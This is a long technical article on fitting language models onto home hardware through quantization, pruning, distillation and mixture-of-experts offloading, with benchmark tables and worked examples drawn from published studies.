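*Which Quantization Should I Use?*, Kurt's study of llama.cpp formats, tests three "3-bit" versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Their average scores on five tests were 65.5, 68.1 and 68.8, compared with 69.5 for the 16-bit original. Judging by their file sizes, these versions actually use about 3.6, 4.0 and 4.3 bits per weight, so only the lowest-scoring one is clearly below 4 bits.

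*Any-Rate* (2026) tested lower precisions on four models with 3 to 14 billion weights. On average, its method keeps 95% of the 16-bit accuracy at 3.5 bits but only 69% at 2 bits, where it still beat each rival method on all four models. The method loses some accuracy by putting several precisions in a single file, so a file made for one precision might do better. But accuracy probably does fall faster at lower precisions, which fits the earlier rule that each bit removed roughly quadruples the average squared error in the weights.

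Retraining a model with the rounding included reduces the decline in ability but doesn't eliminate it. When Zhang did this for models with 125 million to 8 billion weights, perplexity rose fairly steadily as precision fell from 16 bits to 2, then jumped at 1 bit.

Larger models seem to lose less ability at very low precision. *Towards Green AI* (Basta, 2026), a thesis on the energy use of quantized models, summarises a study of 11 model families, with between 125 million and 180 billion weights, in which the larger models tolerated more aggressive rounding of their weights (Li and colleagues, 2024). This is a problem for phones. They have the least memory and so the most to gain from 2-bit files, but they can only hold the small models that 2-bit rounding damages most.

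### What short tests can miss

Many benchmarks test single short answers, but people increasingly use models for long documents and tasks with many steps. If each step has a small chance of going wrong, a slight loss of precision could matter much more over a long task.

Kurt's smallest 3-bit file shows this pattern. Its score fell by 0.6 points on a test that involves choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, but by 9.3 points, from 77.6% to 68.3%, on school mathematics problems that take several steps. To see how this could happen, suppose each problem took ten steps and any mistake made the final answer wrong. A score of 77.6% would then mean getting each step right about 97.5% of the time, since 0.975¹⁰ is about 0.776. A fall to 96.3% per step would explain the whole drop.

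At 4 bits the effect is much weaker. Kurtić and colleagues tested six reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. They sampled 20 answers to each question because the results varied so much. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, kept 93.5% of its score, and the others, with 7 to 70 billion weights, kept 97.2% to 99.5%. The long-text results in the first table, from inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, are similarly reassuring.

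For agents, the best evidence comes from García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering*. They gave models 15 tasks, such as cleaning up a public transport timetable, on a single RTX 4090. The agents could read files, run code and fix their mistakes before submitting. Each model attempted each task five times, and a program checked the files it produced. This is how often three models from the Qwen 3.5 family succeeded:

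| Model | 4 bits | 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 10.7% | 9.3% |
| 4B | 77.3% | 69.3% |
| 9B | 80.0% | 81.3% |

None of these differences is statistically distinguishable from zero. However, with only 15 tasks the study could easily miss a real loss. For the 9B model, the 95% confidence interval runs from the 4-bit version being 10.7 points worse to its being 8 points better. (All the models, including the 16-bit ones, also ran with the KV cache at 8 bits, so the study says nothing about what that costs.)

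Agents may be less sensitive to rounding than their long transcripts would suggest, because they can run their code and notice when it fails. When García-Carrasco and colleagues replaced the 9B model's tools with a summary of the input files, its success rate was 46.7% at 16 bits and 32.0% at 4 bits. But the 4B model did better at 4 bits than at 16 without tools, so the 9B model's drop may be noise.

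It is still unclear whether quantization costs more ability in less common languages. Methods such as GPTQ use calibration text to choose how to round, and if that text is mostly English, the errors could plausibly fall where they hurt other languages more. Kurtić and colleagues did not test this and list it as a limitation. The Finnish study doesn't settle the question because it had no English version of the same records. Two of its Llama models lost 10 points or more at 4 bits, far more than in Kurtić's tests, but both the language and the quantization method differed. Gemma 3 27B lost almost nothing in Finnish.

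Quantization could also make a model's confidence less reliable without changing its accuracy much. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models were less certain when they were wrong. Across six quantization methods and models with 1 to 70 billion weights, mid-sized models at 4 bits did best on this test, ahead of the largest and most precise ones. Typing errors and slang in the questions did not hurt 4-bit versions of Llama 3 8B more than they hurt the original. The questions were short, so the results may not carry over to long tasks.

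### A larger model in fewer bits, or a smaller one in more

Home users have a fixed amount of memory, so they have to choose between more weights and more bits per weight. For example, a 16B model at 4 bits takes as much memory as a 4B model at 16 bits.

In *The case for 4-bit precision*, Dettmers and Zettlemoyer (2022) ran more than 35,000 experiments on models with 19 million to 176 billion weights, and plotted accuracy against the total number of bits in each model. For almost any total, 4 bits per weight gave the best accuracy. Going from 16 bits to 4 makes room for four times as many weights, and the extra weights improved accuracy more than the lost precision reduced it. At 3 bits, the damage from rounding outweighed the benefit of a larger model.

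Those models are now old, but the newer agent results show the same pattern. The table below pairs each smaller Qwen 3.5 model at 16 bits with the next size up at 4 bits. File sizes are approximate.

| Smaller model at 16 bits | Success | Larger model at 4 bits | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, 4 GB | 9.3% | 4B, 3 GB | 77.3% |
| 4B, 8 GB | 69.3% | 9B, 6.5 GB | 80.0% |
| 9B, 18 GB | 81.3% | 27B, 17 GB | 98.7% |

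The larger model scores higher in each comparison and takes up slightly less memory. The gap in the middle comparison is small enough to be chance, but the other two are not. The test is somewhat unfair to the smaller models, because at 8 bits they would take half the memory and probably score about the same. A fairer comparison for the 27B model at 4 bits would be a model of about 14B at 8 bits, which the study did not include. The 27B model could well score higher than that too, given its 17-point lead over the 9B model.

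A sensible default is therefore the largest model that fits at about 4 bits with some memory left for the KV cache. The choice is less clear when the larger model only fits at 3 bits. Basta reports Li and colleagues' finding that a big model at 3 bits can beat a smaller one at higher precision in the same memory. This conflicts somewhat with the older result, and the better choice probably depends on the method and the models' size. At 2 bits, models lose around 30% of their accuracy, which is usually too much.

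The 8-bit version of a model is a better choice than the 4-bit version if there is enough memory for it. In the Finnish study, Qwen3 4B lost nearly 6 points at 4 bits and nothing at 8. Its 8-bit weights need only about 4 GB.

### Why heavily trained models lose more

The advice to use 4 bits may not last, because the cost of rounding depends on how a model was trained. Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained hundreds of small models on different amounts of text, then quantized them. They found that the damage roughly follows this formula:

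added loss = C × (Dᵃ ÷ Nᵇ) × e^(−P ÷ c)

Loss measures how badly the model predicts text. D is the number of training tokens, N the number of weights, P the number of bits after quantization, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The penalty grows with the amount of training data per weight and shrinks quickly as bits are added. One intuitive explanation is that a model trained on more text packs more information into each weight, so rounding destroys more of it.

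In the formula, extra training data always improves the 16-bit model, but by less and less, while the rounding penalty keeps growing. Past a certain point, the penalty grows faster than the benefit, so more training makes the quantized model worse. Models quantized to fewer bits reach that point sooner.

The Llama 3.1 results are consistent with this. Meta trained all three sizes on roughly 15 trillion tokens, which is about 1,900 tokens per weight for the 8B model and 37 for the 405B. On both sets of academic questions, the 8B model lost the most accuracy at 4 bits and the 405B lost the least. But these results can't separate the effect of training data from the effect of model size.

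If the formula holds for larger models, it limits how far quantization can go. Developers make small models more capable by training them on enormous amounts of text, which makes their weights harder to round without losing ability. The models that home users most want to compress would then lose the most ability. However, Kumar and colleagues only tested their predictions on models of up to 1.7 billion weights, and the Qwen 3.5 results show no clear loss at 4 bits in much newer models. The formula also describes rounding done after training. A developer can avoid part of the loss by including the rounding in training, but someone who downloads a finished 16-bit model usually can't.

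## How pruning and distillation make smaller models

Quantizing a model below about 4 bits per weight usually reduces its ability too much to justify the memory saved. To shrink the model further, developers have to reduce the number of weights. They can remove parts of a trained model (pruning) or train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one (distillation). Many do both, because distillation is a good way to recover ability lost in pruning.

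### Deciding which weights to remove

In 1989, Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, pruned a network that read handwritten digits from postal codes. It had only 2,578 weights. The obvious approach is to delete the weights closest to zero, but a small weight can matter a lot if the network's error is very sensitive to it. They therefore estimated how much the error would rise if each weight became zero:

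saliency = ½ × h × w²

Here w is the weight and h is the curvature of the error, or how sharply the error rises as the weight moves away from its trained value. The slope doesn't appear because training has brought it to about zero. A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 50 has a saliency of 0.25. A weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 1 has a saliency of only 0.125, so it should be removed first even though it is five times as large.

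Le Cun and his colleagues deleted the weights with the lowest saliency, retrained the network, and repeated. They could remove about 1,500 weights, or 60%, with almost no change in the error on new digits. Their saliency estimates were accurate only for about the first 800 deletions, partly because the formula treats each weight as independent of the others.

Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, accounted for the interactions between weights. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, also adjusts the remaining weights after each deletion to make up for the loss. GPTQ makes the same adjustment after rounding a weight to the nearest value on a grid instead of setting it to zero.

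Doing this exactly takes far too long for a language model. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, made it practical with much the same shortcuts that they had used in GPTQ. For every 128 columns of a layer's weight matrix, SparseGPT deletes the weights with the lowest value of:

w² ÷ [H⁻¹]qq

H is again the matrix that records how the layer's inputs vary together. Pruning a model with 175 billion weights took about four hours on one A100.

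Wanda, from Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, is simpler still. It multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of the input that the weight acts on:

score = |w| × ‖x‖

Suppose the eight weights from the quantization example (0.12, −0.40, 0.33, 0.07, −0.21, 0.70, −0.04 and 0.28) all feed the same output. Deleting the half with the smallest magnitudes removes 0.12, 0.07, −0.21 and −0.04. But if the input to the 0.07 weight is typically ten times as large as the others, that weight's score is 0.7, the same as the largest weight's. Wanda then keeps it and deletes 0.28 instead.

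Wanda does not change the weights it keeps. Its score is the square root of SparseGPT's score with the interactions between inputs left out, so in a sense it goes back to Le Cun's original simplification. Calculating the scores for a 7B model took half a second, compared with over three minutes for SparseGPT.

The table shows average accuracy on short questions after each method set half of the weights to zero, with no retraining. The average for the OPT model comes from a different set of tests than the others.

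| Model | Original | Smallest weights removed | SparseGPT | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 175B | 70.3% | 31.1% | 70.5% | – |
| LLaMA 7B | 60.0% | 46.9% | 54.9% | 54.2% |
| LLaMA 65B | 67.0% | 62.7% | 66.3% | 66.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 67.1% | 60.9% | 67.3% | 67.0% |

The largest models lose almost nothing, while the 7B model loses 5 or 6 points. Frantar and Alistarh suspect that big models have more weights than they need. If so, the small models that people run at home may be worse candidates for pruning than these results suggest, because their heavy training probably leaves fewer unneeded weights. Removing much more than 50% of the weights is also risky. When Wanda removed 70% of LLaMA 7B's weights, the model's perplexity rose from 5.7 to 84.5.

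### Why scattered zeros save so little

Setting half of the weights to zero does not halve the size of the file. The formats that most home users download give every weight its own slot, so a zero takes up as much space as any other value. A special format could store only the surviving weights, but it would also have to record where they belong. The simplest way is to use one extra bit for every position:

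bits per weight = share of weights kept × bits for each one + 1

Removing half the weights cuts a 16-bit model to 9 bits per original weight, a saving of 44%. It cuts a 4-bit model to 3 bits, a saving of only 25%. For a 4-bit model with 27B parameters, this reduces the weights from 13.5 GB to 10.1 GB, excluding the scales.

A half-pruned 4-bit model therefore takes up as much memory as an ordinary 3-bit one. Frantar and Alistarh compared the two on OPT 175B, and the pruned version had the better perplexity, 8.29 against 8.68. But the 3-bit version used GPTQ, and newer methods such as QuIP# lose much less at 3 bits, so the pruned version may no longer be better.

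Scattered zeros don't make a model much faster either, because graphics chips process weights in regular blocks and can't easily skip individual zeros. Recent Nvidia chips can skip zeros if exactly two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, but this restriction lowers accuracy. When Sun and colleagues imposed the pattern on LLaMA 7B, accuracy fell to 48.5%, compared with 54.2% when the zeros could be in any position. On an A6000, a workstation card, the pattern made individual matrix multiplications about 1.6 times as fast, but the whole model only 1.24 times as fast.

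The pattern also removes the reason for pruning a big model instead of using a smaller one. With zeros allowed in any position, the half-pruned LLaMA 65B scored 66.7%, slightly above the unpruned 30B model's 65.4%. With two zeros in every four weights, its score fell to 62.8%. Someone with a gaming card is usually better off with a smaller model at 4 bits.

### Removing whole layers, channels and experts

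Removing a whole layer, or a whole row or column of a weight matrix, leaves a smaller but otherwise ordinary model. The model needs no record of missing positions and runs at full speed in existing software. But this approach does much more damage than removing individual weights, because it discards useful weights along with useless ones.

Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, used this approach at Nvidia to turn a 15.6B model into an 8.3B one called Minitron. At 4.5 bits per weight, that reduces the weights from 8.8 GB to 4.7 GB. They ran 1,024 text samples through the model, measured the activations from each neuron, attention head and channel, and removed those with the weakest activations first. For layers, they compared each layer's input with its output, on the principle that a layer that barely changes its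 input contributes little.

Before retraining, the pruned model was nearly useless. Its predictions differed from the original model's by 6.33 on one measure, about half the 12.27 of a network with random weights. After retraining on 1.8 billion tokens, the pruned model's score fell to 0.37, while the random network's was still 2.34. So the pruned model had kept a lot of what the original had learned, even though its output before retraining hardly showed it.

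Retraining is necessary because each layer learned to work with the outputs of the layers before it. Removing a layer gives all the later ones inputs unlike those in training, and the remaining weights need more training to adapt. Retraining can also change which parts are best to remove. Removing only neurons and heads initially did less harm than also removing channels, but it did more harm after retraining.

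For the final model, Muralidharan and colleagues retrained on 94 billion tokens, about 1% of what the original had needed. They compared it with an 8.5B model that Nvidia had trained from scratch on 3.8 trillion tokens:

| Test | Original, 15.6B | Pruned, 8.3B | From scratch, 8.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic questions | 66.6% | 63.8% | 54.7% |
| School mathematics | 48.5% | 51.3% | 24.0% |
| Writing code | 35.4% | 31.6% | 20.7% |

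This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of pruning. The model trained from scratch belongs to an earlier generation, and better training data probably explains part of the gap. The pruned model even beats the original at mathematics, which pruning alone could hardly achieve. Meta's Llama 3 8B is a fairer comparison. It scored 65.3% on the academic questions but was trained on over 15 trillion tokens.

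Pruning therefore saves computation for a developer that wants models in several sizes. Nvidia estimates that training 15B, 8B and 4B models from scratch takes 1.8 times as much computation as producing them this way. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) applies the same method to a Polish-language model. Pruning is much less useful to hobbyists, since retraining on 94 billion tokens would probably take years on a single gaming card.

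Pruned models can do without retraining in one important case. In a mixture of experts, deleting an expert changes nothing for the tokens that never used it. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, score each expert like this:

expert score = average of (router's weighting × size of the expert's output)

The average covers only the tokens that the router sends to that expert. Averaging over all tokens would give low scores to rarely used specialists that matter a great deal when the model does need them. Deleting the least-used experts does exactly that kind of harm. When Lasby and colleagues removed half of the experts this way from two very large open-weight models, their coding scores fell from over 60% to 1% and 6%. Removing half with REAP gave these results:

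| Test | Qwen3-Coder 480B | With half its experts | Kimi K2, 1 trillion weights | With half its experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 63.6% | 61.9% | 63.1% | 62.4% |
| Fixing bugs in real software | 54.0% | 52.2% | 55.4% | 57.6% |
| Using tools over several turns | 38.0% | 37.1% | 35.5% | 16.4% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 75.0% | 69.2% | 78.0% | 64.3% |

Coding ability holds up very well, but Kimi K2's score drops by more than half on longer tool use and by 14 points on general questions. These results depend heavily on the calibration text, which for these models included a lot of code. When Lasby and colleagues calibrated on general web text instead, coding ability collapsed, and several models scored zero. The method seems to turn a general model into a specialist in whatever the calibration text covers.

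They also tested merging similar experts instead of deleting them. The router normally mixes two experts in different proportions for each token, but merging them fixes the proportions. With half its experts merged by one leading method, Qwen3 30B's coding score fell from 55.8% to 36.4%, compared with 54.1% under REAP, which deletes experts. On multiple-choice questions, the merged model scored higher, 54.2% to 50.3%. Some earlier studies tested only multiple choice, which in this case would have favored the worse method for writing code.

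Even with half its experts removed, Kimi K2 is far too big for a home machine. Qwen3 30B is a more practical case. Removing half its experts would shrink its weights, stored at about 4.5 bits each, from about 17 GB to roughly 9 GB, which fits on a 16 GB card. The model would not generate text noticeably faster, because the router would still use eight experts for each token.

### What a teacher's probabilities add

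Distillation trains a small model, called the student, to imitate a large one, called the teacher. The student doesn't need to be a cut-down copy of the teacher. In ordinary training, a student is told only which token actually came next at each position in a text. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) pointed out in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* that a teacher can supply much more information, because it gives a probability to every possible answer. These probabilities are called soft targets.

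Suppose a sentence begins "She poured the tea into the", the next word is "cup", and the vocabulary has only three words:

| | cup | mug | piano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Teacher | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| Student A | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Student B | 60% | 5% | 35% |

Training measures a student's error with the cross-entropy, −Σ p × ln q, where p is the target probability of each word and q is the student's. Against the right answer alone, both students have an error of −ln 0.6, or 0.51, so ordinary training treats them as equally good. Against the teacher's probabilities, student A's error is 0.58 and student B's is 0.81. The teacher's probabilities contain the information that a mug is a reasonable place for tea and a piano is not. A student would need many more sentences to learn this from ordinary training.

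A good teacher is often so confident that the other probabilities are too small to have much effect. Hinton and colleagues therefore soften them with a number called the temperature, T. A network first gives each word a raw score z, then converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of word i = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ ÷ T)

The teacher's scores in the example are 6, 4 and 0, and the table uses T = 1. At T = 2 the probabilities become 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%, so "mug" and "piano" count for more. The full loss combines both kinds of target:

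loss = λ × T² × (error against the teacher, both at temperature T) + (1 − λ) × (error against the right answer, at temperature 1)

λ sets the balance between the two, and Hinton and colleagues got the best results when the teacher counted for considerably more. The factor T² is there because a higher temperature weakens the teacher's influence on training by about that much.

They tested this on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller one made 146 when trained in the ordinary way, and 74 when trained with the large network's soft targets at T = 20. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for other digits.

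Language models can use a simpler recipe. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), a large study from Apple, found that a temperature of T = 1 worked best and that leaving out the right answer made no clear difference.

### Training on generated text

Soft targets require the teacher's probabilities, which in practice usually means having its weights. But a student can also learn from text that the teacher has written. If the teacher completes the tea sentence a thousand times, it will write "cup" about 879 times and "mug" about 119 times. A student trained on those sentences in the ordinary way moves towards the same probabilities, though with more noise. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from an American AI company, notes that training on soft targets and training on the teacher's text have the same objective.

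The best-known example is DeepSeek's R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company taught a 671B mixture of experts to write out long chains of reasoning, mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. DeepSeek then trained ordinary Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights on roughly 800,000 text samples from one stage of this work. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), about 600,000 of the samples were reasoning problems and the rest covered writing and other general tasks.

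R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American school students. Thinking Machines Lab reports scores of 69.7% for the 14B student model and 55.5% for the 7B one. The 7B model keeps 70% of R1's score with about 1% of its weights, though the training samples concentrated on tasks like competition mathematics. The 32B and 70B students beat OpenAI's o1-mini at coding and mathematics, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). An 8B student distilled from a later version of R1 scored 86% on AIME 2024, higher than the original R1.

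DeepSeek also trained a 32B model with large-scale reinforcement learning and no teacher, and it did worse than the distilled model. This is probably because reinforcement learning can only strengthen good reasoning that a model already produces sometimes. A small model seldom produces any on hard problems, whereas a teacher can supply as many worked examples as the developer will pay for.

### On-policy distillation

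A student model that trains only on its teacher's text is never trained on its own mistakes. If it makes an early error that the teacher would not have made, it has to continue from text unlike any in its training, and it may then make more errors. Thinking Machines Lab compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. Reinforcement learning uses the student's own attempts, but it is like playing chess without a coach, because the only feedback is whether you won.

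On-policy distillation combines the two. The student writes an answer, and the teacher then reads it and works out how likely it would have been to write each token itself. Each token gets a penalty:

penalty = ln(student's probability) − ln(teacher's probability)

If student B from the tea example writes "piano", the penalty is ln 0.35 − ln 0.002, or about 5. If it writes "mug", the penalty is about −0.9, which is a reward, because the teacher gives that word a higher probability than the student does. The average penalty over many answers is called the reverse KL divergence, and it is zero when the two models behave identically. The teacher only has to score the student's answers, which is much faster than generating its own.

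In one of Thinking Machines Lab's examples, a 4B student incorrectly answered a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan because it treated the question as pure arithmetic and ignored the melting. The teacher heavily penalized the words that began the wrong line of reasoning but barely penalized the final answer, which followed from everything before it. Reinforcement learning would have marked the whole attempt as wrong without locating the mistake.

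The savings are large. Starting from an 8B model that had already trained on a teacher's text, the developers of Qwen3 compared two ways of improving it further:

| Training | AIME 2024 | Graduate-level science | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Plus reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Plus on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

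Thinking Machines Lab found something similar. It raised an 8B model from 60% to 70% with about 77,000 prompts, and estimates that training on the teacher's text alone would have needed about two million in total. The lab made that estimate by extending a trend line well past the data, so the claimed saving of 9 to 30 times is rough.

The method became routine in 2026. The Chinese models MiMo and GLM-5 both used it, and LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes adding it to a freely available training program. In a test on a single server with eight B200 chips, LMSYS used it to teach Qwen3.5 35B a teacher model's habit of reasoning more briefly, without loss of performance. Shorter reasoning is especially useful on home machines. It is less clear how well the method works for very long tasks, and it can fail if the teacher and student are poorly matched.

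### When a teacher helps and when it doesn't

Distillation looks like a free lunch, but the study from Apple shows that there are limits. Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the results. It is complicated, but it has this structure:

student's loss = teacher's loss + shortfall in imitating the teacher

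The student's shortfall shrinks as it gets more weights and training text. As the teacher improves, it becomes harder for the student to imitate, and eventually the shortfall grows faster than the teacher's loss falls, so a better teacher produces a worse student. Busbridge and colleagues found that the teacher's size matters only through its loss, so a small, well-trained teacher works as well as a larger one with the same loss and takes less compute to run.

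They also compared distillation with ordinary training on the same amount of text. Distillation works better when text or computing power is limited. With enough of both, ordinary training catches up and usually overtakes it, because real text contains things the teacher never learned. Ordinary training takes longer to catch up when the student is larger. If the developer also has to train the teacher, and will use it for only one student, ordinary training is always better. Distillation makes sense when the teacher already exists or has other uses.

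This fits Nvidia's experience with Minitron, where the teacher already existed and retraining was short. The implications for the small models people run at home are less clear. Llama 3.1 8B trained on about 30 times as much text as any model in Apple's experiments, and these results don't show whether a teacher would still have helped. The study also covers only basic training on web text, so it doesn't contradict DeepSeek's results, in which the teacher supplied long chains of reasoning that are rare on the web.

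### Distilling closed models

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private but sells the model's output, which is enough to train a student. This text is fairly cheap. If DeepSeek's 800,000 samples averaged 5,000 tokens each, they would total 4 billion tokens, which would cost $40,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million. Terms of service may forbid training on the output, but an account used to collect training data can look much like any other busy customer's account.

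Some copying may be unintentional. Guo and colleagues write that the base model for R1 trained only on web pages and e-books, but some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. They accept that the model may have picked up knowledge from these answers indirectly. They also say that DeepSeek did not deliberately add OpenAI's text in the final phase of that training, though this does not rule out deliberate additions in earlier phases.

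The dispute escalated in July 2026, when Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model close to the top of several independent rankings, and promised to publish its weights. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) reports that American developers were furious about competitors distilling their models. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of building an internal platform for "large scale distillation against U.S. models". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible.

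The statements that Uren quotes include no evidence that an outsider could check, such as numbers of accounts or requests. A provider may well have such records, but they would show only what somebody asked for, not how much the answers improved another company's model. Similar writing from two models doesn't prove much either, since both may have been trained on the same AI-written web pages.

Two observers doubt that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that distillation could not account for it, which carries some weight because OpenAI would benefit if people believed the opposite. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, thinks people overstate the effect of distillation and that it is becoming less important as training methods change.

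The technical evidence partly supports them. The most efficient method, on-policy distillation, needs the teacher's probability for each token the student writes, and closed services seldom provide that. Thinking Machines Lab also warns that a student trained on copied answers can learn the teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy. But Ball and Kratsios could both be right. Moonshot may have saved months by distilling American models on a large scale and still owe most of Kimi K3's ability to its own work.

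Withholding a model's weights only partly protects an ability that the provider wants to keep on its servers, because every customer who uses the ability receives examples that could train a student model. The provider can make copying harder by hiding the model's chains of reasoning, which are probably the most valuable part for a student, or by restricting the ability to customers it has checked. Narrow skills that a few hundred thousand examples can demonstrate are likely to be the hardest to protect. Broad knowledge is harder to copy into a small student, which lacks the capacity to store it.

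Providers are less able to prevent distillation of an ability once any developer publishes the weights of a large model that has it. Anyone with enough hardware can then use that model's full probabilities and on-policy distillation to train a student small enough for a gaming card. No provider can log those requests or close the account. Publishing a model far too big to run at home can therefore still lead to more capable home models.

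## Model designs and software that save memory

Even a well-compressed model takes up many gigabytes, but a home machine doesn't have to hold all of it in fast memory or read all of it for every token. Mixture-of-experts models use only a small part of their weights for each token, so software can keep the rest in cheaper, slower memory. Other techniques shrink the KV cache or let a model generate several tokens per pass over its weights.

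### How a mixture of experts works

Each layer of a language model has an attention block, which gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately and usually holds most of the weights. A mixture of experts replaces the feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that chooses among them. Lv, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient CPU-GPU collaborative MoE inference via Adaptive Expert Assignment*, describe what happens to a token in each layer:

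1. The router gives every expert a score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
2. The program selects the K experts with the highest probabilities.
3. It divides each selected expert's probability by the total for all the selected experts, which gives that expert's share, α.
4. The selected experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs in those proportions:

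output = Σ αₑ × (output of expert e)

Suppose a layer has four experts with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and K is 2. The first expert's share is 50 ÷ 80 = 62.5% and the second's is 37.5%. The program doesn't need to read the other two experts' weights for this token, but it may need them for the next one, so they have to be available somewhere.

Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30.5 billion weights and uses 3.3 billion of them for each token, according to *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026). Each of its 48 layers has 128 experts, and the router picks 8 of them for each token. The model uses about one weight in nine, rather than one in 16, because every token also passes through the attention blocks and other shared parts. These figures imply that the experts hold about 29 billion weights and the shared parts hold about 1.5 billion.

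The table compares it with a dense model of the same size, both at 4.5 bits per weight. The speeds are theoretical maximums for one user with a short text.

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Dense 30.5B model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights to store | 17.2 GB | 17.2 GB |
| Weights to read per token | 1.9 GB | 17.2 GB |
| PC main memory, 83 GB/s | 45 tokens/s | 5 tokens/s |
| Shared-memory desktop, 270 GB/s | 145 tokens/s | 16 tokens/s |
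| RTX 5090, 1,792 GB/s | 965 tokens/s | 104 tokens/s |

No program will get close to 965 tokens a second, because at that speed other delays take longer than reading the weights. The design helps most on machines with a lot of slow memory, where it makes a painfully slow model comfortable to use. But a dense model with the same number of weights would usually be somewhat more capable.

### Keeping experts in main memory

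If a model is too big for the graphics card, software can keep the shared parts on the card and most of the experts in main memory. The shared parts of Qwen3-30B-A3B need less than 1 GB at 4.5 bits, so even a small card can hold them and some of the experts.

When the router picks an expert that isn't in the graphics card's memory, the software can either copy it there from main memory or have the main processor (CPU) do the calculation. Copying is slow because the connection between main memory and the card has far less bandwidth than the card's memory. In a test with Qwen3.5 35B, Lv and colleagues found that copying took 3.80 milliseconds per layer, while the card's calculations took only 0.73. Using the CPU avoids the copying, but the CPU must read the expert from slow main memory.

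The most popular programs rely mainly on the CPU when generating text. Zhong, Wang and Chen (2026), in *APTO*, explain that llama.cpp puts all the experts of some layers on the graphics card and leaves those of other layers to the CPU, so the two processors take turns. KTransformers splits the experts within each layer between the two processors, so both can work at once.

In *KTransformers*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2025) ran DeepSeek-V3 with 17 billion of its weights on one graphics card and the other 654 billion in main memory. At 16 bits, it generated 5.87 tokens a second. Letting some experts' outputs arrive one layer late made it a third faster, because the CPU could keep working while the card handled attention. This changes the model's calculations, but with a 4-bit version, delaying six of the eight experts lowered the average score on a broad set of tests by only 0.5%. Skipping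 those six experts altogether lowered it by 13.3%. These speeds came from a server with two CPUs and 2 TB of memory, so they are a poor guide to speeds on a home PC.

FreeToken, a newer program, uses both options at once. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *FreeToken*, calculate how many of the missing experts to copy:

experts to copy = missing experts × (copying bandwidth ÷ CPU bandwidth)

The CPU bandwidth is how fast the CPU can read and process experts when nothing else is using main memory. Copying experts to the GPU also reads from main memory, so the CPU gets only the remaining bandwidth. The formula divides the experts so that the GPU and CPU finish at the same time. On a laptop with an RTX 4060, the copy bandwidth was 11.8 GB/s and the CPU bandwidth was 47.5 GB/s, so if four experts are missing, the program should copy one and leave three to the CPU. On a desktop with an RTX 5090,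 the bandwidths were 49.0 and 53.8 GB/s, so the program should copy nearly all the missing experts.

FreeToken also keeps recently used experts on the card, because consecutive tokens often need the same ones. Yang and colleagues replayed the same sequence of expert choices under three programs' rules, with room on the card for 37% of Qwen3.6 35B's experts. The needed expert was missing from the card 16% of the time with FreeToken's rule, 41% with KTransformers' and 62% with llama.cpp's.

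They report these speeds:

| Model | Hardware | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 35B, 4 bits | laptop with an 8 GB RTX 4060 and 32 GB of main memory | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash 284B, experts at 4 bits | RTX 5090 with about 190 GB of main memory | 22 to 25 |
| GLM-5.2 753B, experts at 4 bits | RTX PRO 6000 with about 550 GB of main memory | 15 |

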